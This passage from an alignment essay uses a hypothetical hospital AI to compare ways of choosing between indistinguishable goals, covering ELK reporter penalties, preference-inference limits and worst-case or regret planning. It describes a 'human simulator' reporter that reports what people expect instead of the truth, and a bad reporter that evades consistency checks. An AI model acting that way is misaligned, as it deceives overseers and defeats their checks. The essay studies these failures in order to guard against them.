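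A model could not extrapolate from a label such as "the evaluator understands L" if every evaluator in training understood L equally badly. If the designer's lessons had partly worked, the designer could label each overseer's feedback with that overseer's score on the 40-patient sorting test, then ask the model to predict the judgement of someone who scores 40. But if the better students had merely picked up their teacher's enthusiasm for L, the model would predict the judgement of an even more enthusiastic evaluator.

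## Choosing and acting when no answer separates the hypotheses

The hospital has patients to treat this week and cannot wait for later delegates who may come to understand L. If no answer separates the goals in time, the designer can choose one goal on other grounds, or keep them all and look for a plan that is tolerable whichever goal is right.

Christiano and colleagues faced the same choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, two reporters that answer equally well. They proposed adding a penalty to the training objective to make training more likely to produce one than the other.

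### Penalties on complexity, time and inconsistency

A penalty on complexity should favour the translator, because the simulator has to contain a model of how people infer things. But the correct translation may also be complicated, and can even be longer than the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues work through this problem in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and have learned to recognise kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally and one that flickers. Each kind is a precise pattern of cells. The translator has to store every cell of the pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator stores only the rules for how the objects behave, so its length grows more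 slowly. If the objects are big enough, the simulator is the shorter program.

A penalty on computation time seems more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the footage, while the translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed. But the translator still has to check every cell of a pattern, and for a large pattern this can take longer than working out the person's inference. Harder training questions might slow the simulator down more, although neither reporter could answer some of them, such as what an encrypted message says. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever set of questions that gives the translator a lasting advantage, and they considered this penalty more promising than their earlier ideas.

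The inconsistency penalty is based on comparing answers across many cases. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him, and it has a 1% chance of doing so. One step in the vault's plan, such as reading one memory location repeatedly, looks harmless but often corrupts the camera. After that step, the predictor assigns tampering a 49% probability, while people, who don't understand the step, assign it 1%.

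The diamond will look safe in about half of these cases. In each of them, the human simulator treats a failed camera and a working vault as equally likely explanations. Across all the cases, it gives tampering a probability of about 25% and a safe diamond about 25%, but both together less than 1%. If the two events were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives tampering 49%, a safe diamond 1%, and both together about 0.5%, which is what independence predicts. A penalty on the human simulator's strange negative correlation would therefore favour the direct translator.

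A bad reporter could respond by computing which correlations people will check and adjusting its answers to remove them. This requires information about where human expectations are wrong, but a model only twice the size of the human one might provide it, without running the full predictor. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth.

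### From reporters to goals

These penalties can help choose between goals that contain rival reporters. "Patients are well" and "the records show that patients are well" differ much as the translator and the simulator do, so a penalty that favours the translator should also favour the first goal.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalising a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, since the forecast of what people will see comes last. This penalty would count against a goal defined by the records. It fails when the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute what is true, for example if a robber first tampers with the camera and then steals the diamond only if nobody will find out.

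Goals A and B, however, contain the same correct translation of H and differ only in the weight they give to L. The AI computes both H and L for its forecasts anyway, so any difference in computing time has nothing to do with whether L matters. Consistency doesn't help either. Conflicting reports are suspicious because they all describe the same world, but A and B each assign every patient a single number, so neither can be inconsistent.

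Only the complexity penalty seems to carry over. Goal A has one term and goal B has two, which many people would consider a good reason to choose A.

### Why simplicity doesn't recover preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined an easier version of the problem, in which an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer has to split this behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases.

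Any reward function fits, because some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. The usual remedy is to prefer the pair with the shortest description. But three absurd pairs are about as short as any pair can be:

- The person values nothing, and her planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
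- She values doing anything except what she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each pair is little more than a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account, such as one in which a person wants her patients well but sometimes makes mistakes, will be longer than these pairs. They also point out that reversing both parts of the sensible account takes only a few more symbols. The reversed account describes a person who wants her patients ill and is extremely bad at making them ill.

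An AI can do great harm by choosing the wrong pair. If the reward function could be anything, then whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible.

The result about simplicity is only partly formal, because it depends on writing the descriptions in a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition. Inferring values may still be possible, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which it can't get from observation alone. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

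One such assumption is the logistic rule for human choice, under which people tend to choose what they value more. It rules out the overseer who secretly wants her patients ill, but it doesn't help with L, because the overseers' choices don't depend on L.

Reversing the weight on L is even easier than reversing a whole person. From here on, goal C means H − 2(L − 0.5), which penalises L as much as B rewards it. This replaces the earlier goal C, which penalised L in place of an illness. The new C differs from B by one sign. An engineer who had labelled L the other way round would have written C where we write B, so a preference for short descriptions gives no reason to choose between them.

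### Simpler in which ontology?

Goal A still looks simpler than B or C, but only because we have been describing patients with the variables H and L. Suppose the AI's model instead has a single variable G, with these values:

| Patient | G |
|---|---|
| Well, L = 1 | 2 |
| Ill, L = 1 | 1 |
| Well, L = 0 | 0 |
| Ill, L = 0 | −1 |

G carries the same information as H and L together. In this ontology, goal B is "G", while goal A is "1 if G is even and 0 if G is odd", which seems a bizarre goal. A designer who penalised goals for their complexity in the AI's own variables would choose B.

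Description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between them, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this constant can be arbitrarily large. In most of science this hardly matters, because enough data will outweigh any fixed difference in length. It matters in the hospital because the overseers' answers never change the relative odds of the rival goals. A common simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of length, so a goal that is 20 bits shorter than its rival starts with odds of about a million to one in its favor.

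The designer could insist that hypotheses be written in human concepts, in which A is short and nobody can write down B. That may be a sensible policy, but it means choosing to ignore L. If the overseers would have come to care about L, they would lose just as much as if the AI had chosen A by mistake.

### Three goals and three plans

A designer who doesn't want to pick a goal can keep all three and compare plans. Suppose the hospital has run out of the treatment that leaves 90% of patients well without changing L. It still has plans X, Y and Z. Plan Z is an older treatment that leaves 70% well and, as usual, L at 1 in half of them.

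| | Plan X | Plan Y | Plan Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the patient is well | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Share of patients with L at 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value under goal A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Value under goal B | −0.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Value under goal C | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average over A, B and C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Worst of A, B and C | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Worst of A and B only | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

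Averaging over the three goals picks plan X. The weights on L cancel, so an AI that gives all three goals equal probability behaves exactly as if it were certain of A. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) notes more generally that averaging over possible rewards is the same as planning with the average reward, so the uncertainty has no effect.

A small change in the AI's probabilities can also change which plan has the higher average. If the AI gives B a probability of 36% and C 30%, plan Y's average is higher than plan X's, at 0.86 to 0.84. No answer from the overseers could have produced that six-point difference between B and C, so the choice of treatment would depend entirely on the AI's starting assumptions.

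Guarding against the worst case means choosing plan Z. If A is right, this choice loses 0.2 per patient, so 200 more people in every thousand stay ill because of a property that doesn't matter. If B is right, Z is worth 0.8 more than X, and if C is right, it is worth 0.9 more than Y.

If C is left off the list, the worst case for plan Y becomes 0.8, so the cautious rule picks Y and sets L to 1 in everyone. Averaging A and B also picks Y. If C is right, both rules have chosen the worst of the three plans, because even the cautious rule protects people only against goals on the list.

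A program that searches for rival goals could easily find A, then B, and stop, producing the shorter list. But the overseers' answers fit H + 2k(L − 0.5) whether k is positive or negative, so any list that includes B should also include C, unless there is a separate reason to think that L can only be good. A program can construct C from B by flipping the sign of the term that depends on L.

### Planning for the worst reward

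Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested worst-case planning in a small simulated world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. She forgets that lava might exist and writes a reward function that works on her practice maps, which contain none.

Their method treats this reward function as evidence about what she wants on maps like the ones she had in mind. A reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so the robot should consider it just as likely as the one she wrote. The robot samples many rewards that fit, each a list of weights w, and chooses the path ξ that has the highest value of

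min over the sampled w of w · φ(ξ),

where φ(ξ) lists the features of the path.

The test maps were 5% lava. In the hardest tests, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers for each square, whose pattern depended on the terrain. The cautious robot still entered lava much less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. All the methods did worse when the robot received a terrain classifier's output instead of the raw numbers. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes misclassified lava as the target. The classifier made it harder for the cautious robot to find rewards that fitted the designer's and to work out how uncertain to be about them.

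Lava that has no feature of its own is somewhat like L, but the designer knows what lava is and would recognise it at once. Lava squares also look unlike anything on the practice maps, whereas half the hospital's patients already have L at 1. Under plan Y, the group as a whole is strange even though each patient in it looks ordinary.

It therefore matters whether the AI takes the worst case separately for each part of a plan. In Lavaland, planning worked better when the robot took the worst reward separately for each step of its path, probably because it had only a sample of the possible rewards. The hospital's equivalent is to take the worst goal separately for each patient. A well patient then scores 0, because that is the score under C if L is 1 and under B if L is 0. An ill patient scores −1. Plan X therefore scores −0.1, plan Y −0.2 and plan Z −0.3, so the AI picks X, as it would if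 L didn't matter.

### Where to put zero

Adding a constant to a goal doesn't change which plans it favours, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it can change the worst case. Goals B and C measure L from 0.5. They would rank every plan in the same order if they measured it from 0 or from 1, yet the cautious choice would change:

| L measured from | Worst case for X | Worst case for Y | Worst case for Z | Choice |
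|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −0.3 | X |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | Z |
| 1 | −1.1 | 0.8 | −0.3 | Y |

Rewards therefore need a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several, and in Lavaland the best was the average of what the robot would have met in training. In the hospital, that means measuring L from 0.5. This is partly justified because the overseers formed their values while L was at 1 in half of all patients, and for that mixture every goal on the list gives the values they reported. But this choice builds in a preference for the way things already are.

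Another solution is to minimise regret. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that worst-case value is not always the right benchmark, and proposes comparing each policy with the best policy under the same possible reward. A constant added to a goal then cancels out. In the hospital, the largest possible regret is 1.9 for plan X, 2.1 for Y and 1.2 for Z, so this rule also picks Z. But it can be less cautious. If B and C gave L only a quarter of the weight, Z would still have the best worst-case value, but X would have the smallest worst-case regret. Without C on the list, the regret rule picks Y too.

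Researchers apply similar ideas to language models by training several reward models and treating their disagreements as uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three existing rules for combining the models' scores, which use the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. It also proposes a single model that outputs a distribution of rewards. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) offers a proof that taking variance into account when training the policy reduces risk.

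In the hospital example, the scores for plan X under A, B and C have a variance of about 0.67, and those for Z have none, so subtracting more than 0.3 times the variance ranks Z above X. But real reward models learn from human answers. If they all learned to reward only H, they would give plan X the same score, and the variance rule would choose it.

### Acting on agreement, or handing the decision back

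A stricter rule is to make a change only if it is an improvement under every goal on the list. Suppose the hospital's current practice leaves 60% of patients well and L as usual, which is worth 0.6 under all three goals. Switching to plan X is not an improvement under goal B, and switching to plan Y is not an improvement under goal C, but switching to plan Z is an improvement under all three. The AI can therefore switch to Z and cure another 100 patients in every thousand without knowing anything about the value of L.

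KWIK learning applies the same rule to classifying examples, and asks a human whenever the hypotheses disagree. Taylor and colleagues explain that, under certain conditions, the learner will ask only a limited number of questions. That guarantee relies on labels that rule out hypotheses, which the hospital's overseers can't supply for plans X and Y, so an AI that kept asking would never finish.

Handing the decision back to the overseers may not help either. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an AI that already knows everything the human knows gains nothing by waiting for her decision. If the overseers see only the health figures, they will choose plan X, and the result will be the same as if the AI had adopted goal A.

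The overseers can give a more useful answer if the AI asks how much caution they want. It could explain that 200 more patients per thousand would be well under plan X than under plan Z, but that X would also remove all variation in a property that normally varies. It could add that nobody knows whether this is good or bad. People can understand that trade-off without understanding L. Their answer won't separate the goals, but it will express a preference about risk that the AI can use to choose between X and Z.

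### Pessimism about the unprecedented

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a guarantee that covers events nobody knows how to describe. Their agent is uncertain about how the world works, including what rewards it will receive. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a fraction β of its belief.
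2. It finds the plan with the best worst-case reward among those models.
3. It lets a mentor, who may be a human, choose the action if the mentor seems likely to do much better, or if every plan has a worst case of zero. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause an event that has no precedent. For any such event, the agent can construct a model that matches the real world until the event happens and never gives reward afterward. No past observation counts against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it and either avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor. Such an event could be "L is at 1 in every patient".

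The probability that the guarantee holds is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(cw), where β is the agent's pessimism, w is its initial belief in the true model, and c is the probability of the disastrous model divided by that of the true one. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor make all the decisions for a long initial period can raise w, which reduces the pessimism needed.

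Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of consulting the mentor falls to zero. However, the true model must be among those the agent considers, and the method is computationally feasible only for very simple sets of models. The guarantee also doesn't cover events that the mentor causes.

The choice of β can determine whether an AI drops a hypothesis. Suppose the hospital AI applies the same cut-off to goals, and gives A a probability of 50%, B 40% and C 10%. With β at 0.95, it keeps all three and picks plan Z. With β at 0.85, A and B are enough because they total 90%, so it drops C and picks plan Y.

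### Does caution forbid everything?

L is only one variable. A large AI model may contain thousands that humans can't name, and every action shifts some of them. For each shift, we can write down a goal that counts it as terrible. If the AI has to respect all these goals, it seems unable to do anything, even give a patient an aspirin.

This objection defeats the strictest rules, because they forbid every option and so give no guidance. If k can be any number, a treatment that raises the share of patients with L at 1 from 50% to 51% loses 2 points per patient when k is −100, and curing everyone could not make up for that. Telling the AI to do nothing doesn't help, because unnamed variables also change when it leaves patients untreated.

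Cohen and Hutter's agent turns to the mentor when it is stuck because every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter assume that actual rewards always exceed some small positive amount, so if the mentor gives an aspirin and reward keeps arriving, that refutes the models that predicted no further reward. They prove that the agent gets stuck in this way only finitely many times. But those models are beliefs about the world, whereas goals A, B and C all predict the same observations, so no amount of experience with aspirin will refute C.

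For goals, a better reply is to limit the weight that an unnamed variable can have. If k must lie between −1 and 1, a shift of one percentage point in L lowers the value of the outcome by at most 0.02. Any treatment that causes that shift and leaves three more patients in a hundred well is then an improvement under every goal. The limit assumes that a change in L can't matter more than twice as much as being well. This is a value judgement, but overseers could at least discuss it.

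Small shifts in many variables could still add up. Suppose a treatment shifts 50 unnamed variables by one point each, with the same limit on each weight. Under a goal that gives all 50 shifts the maximum penalty, the loss is 1. But if each variable is as likely to be good as bad, independently of the others, the total will typically be a gain or loss of about 0.14. A rule that ignores the worst 5% of combinations has to guard against a loss of only about 0.24. This calculation assumes that nobody chose the treatment for its effects on those variables, but an AI pursuing goal B would choose treatments for those effects.

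The designer can also allow for ordinary variation. Among a thousand patients, the number with L at 1 will usually be between about 470 and 530 by chance. A treatment that moved the expected number to 510 would be hard to tell from an ordinary year, whereas plan X moves it to zero. The designer should measure these shifts from a fixed baseline, because otherwise the AI could move the number by ten every year until it reached a thousand.

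With these limits, caution allows most ordinary medicine and still rules out X and Y. But it can also rule out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If goal B is right, plan Y is one of those good options, worth 1.1 more per patient than plan Z. The hospital can recover some of that value later if it can still change L in the patients it has treated and someone knows by then which way to change it.
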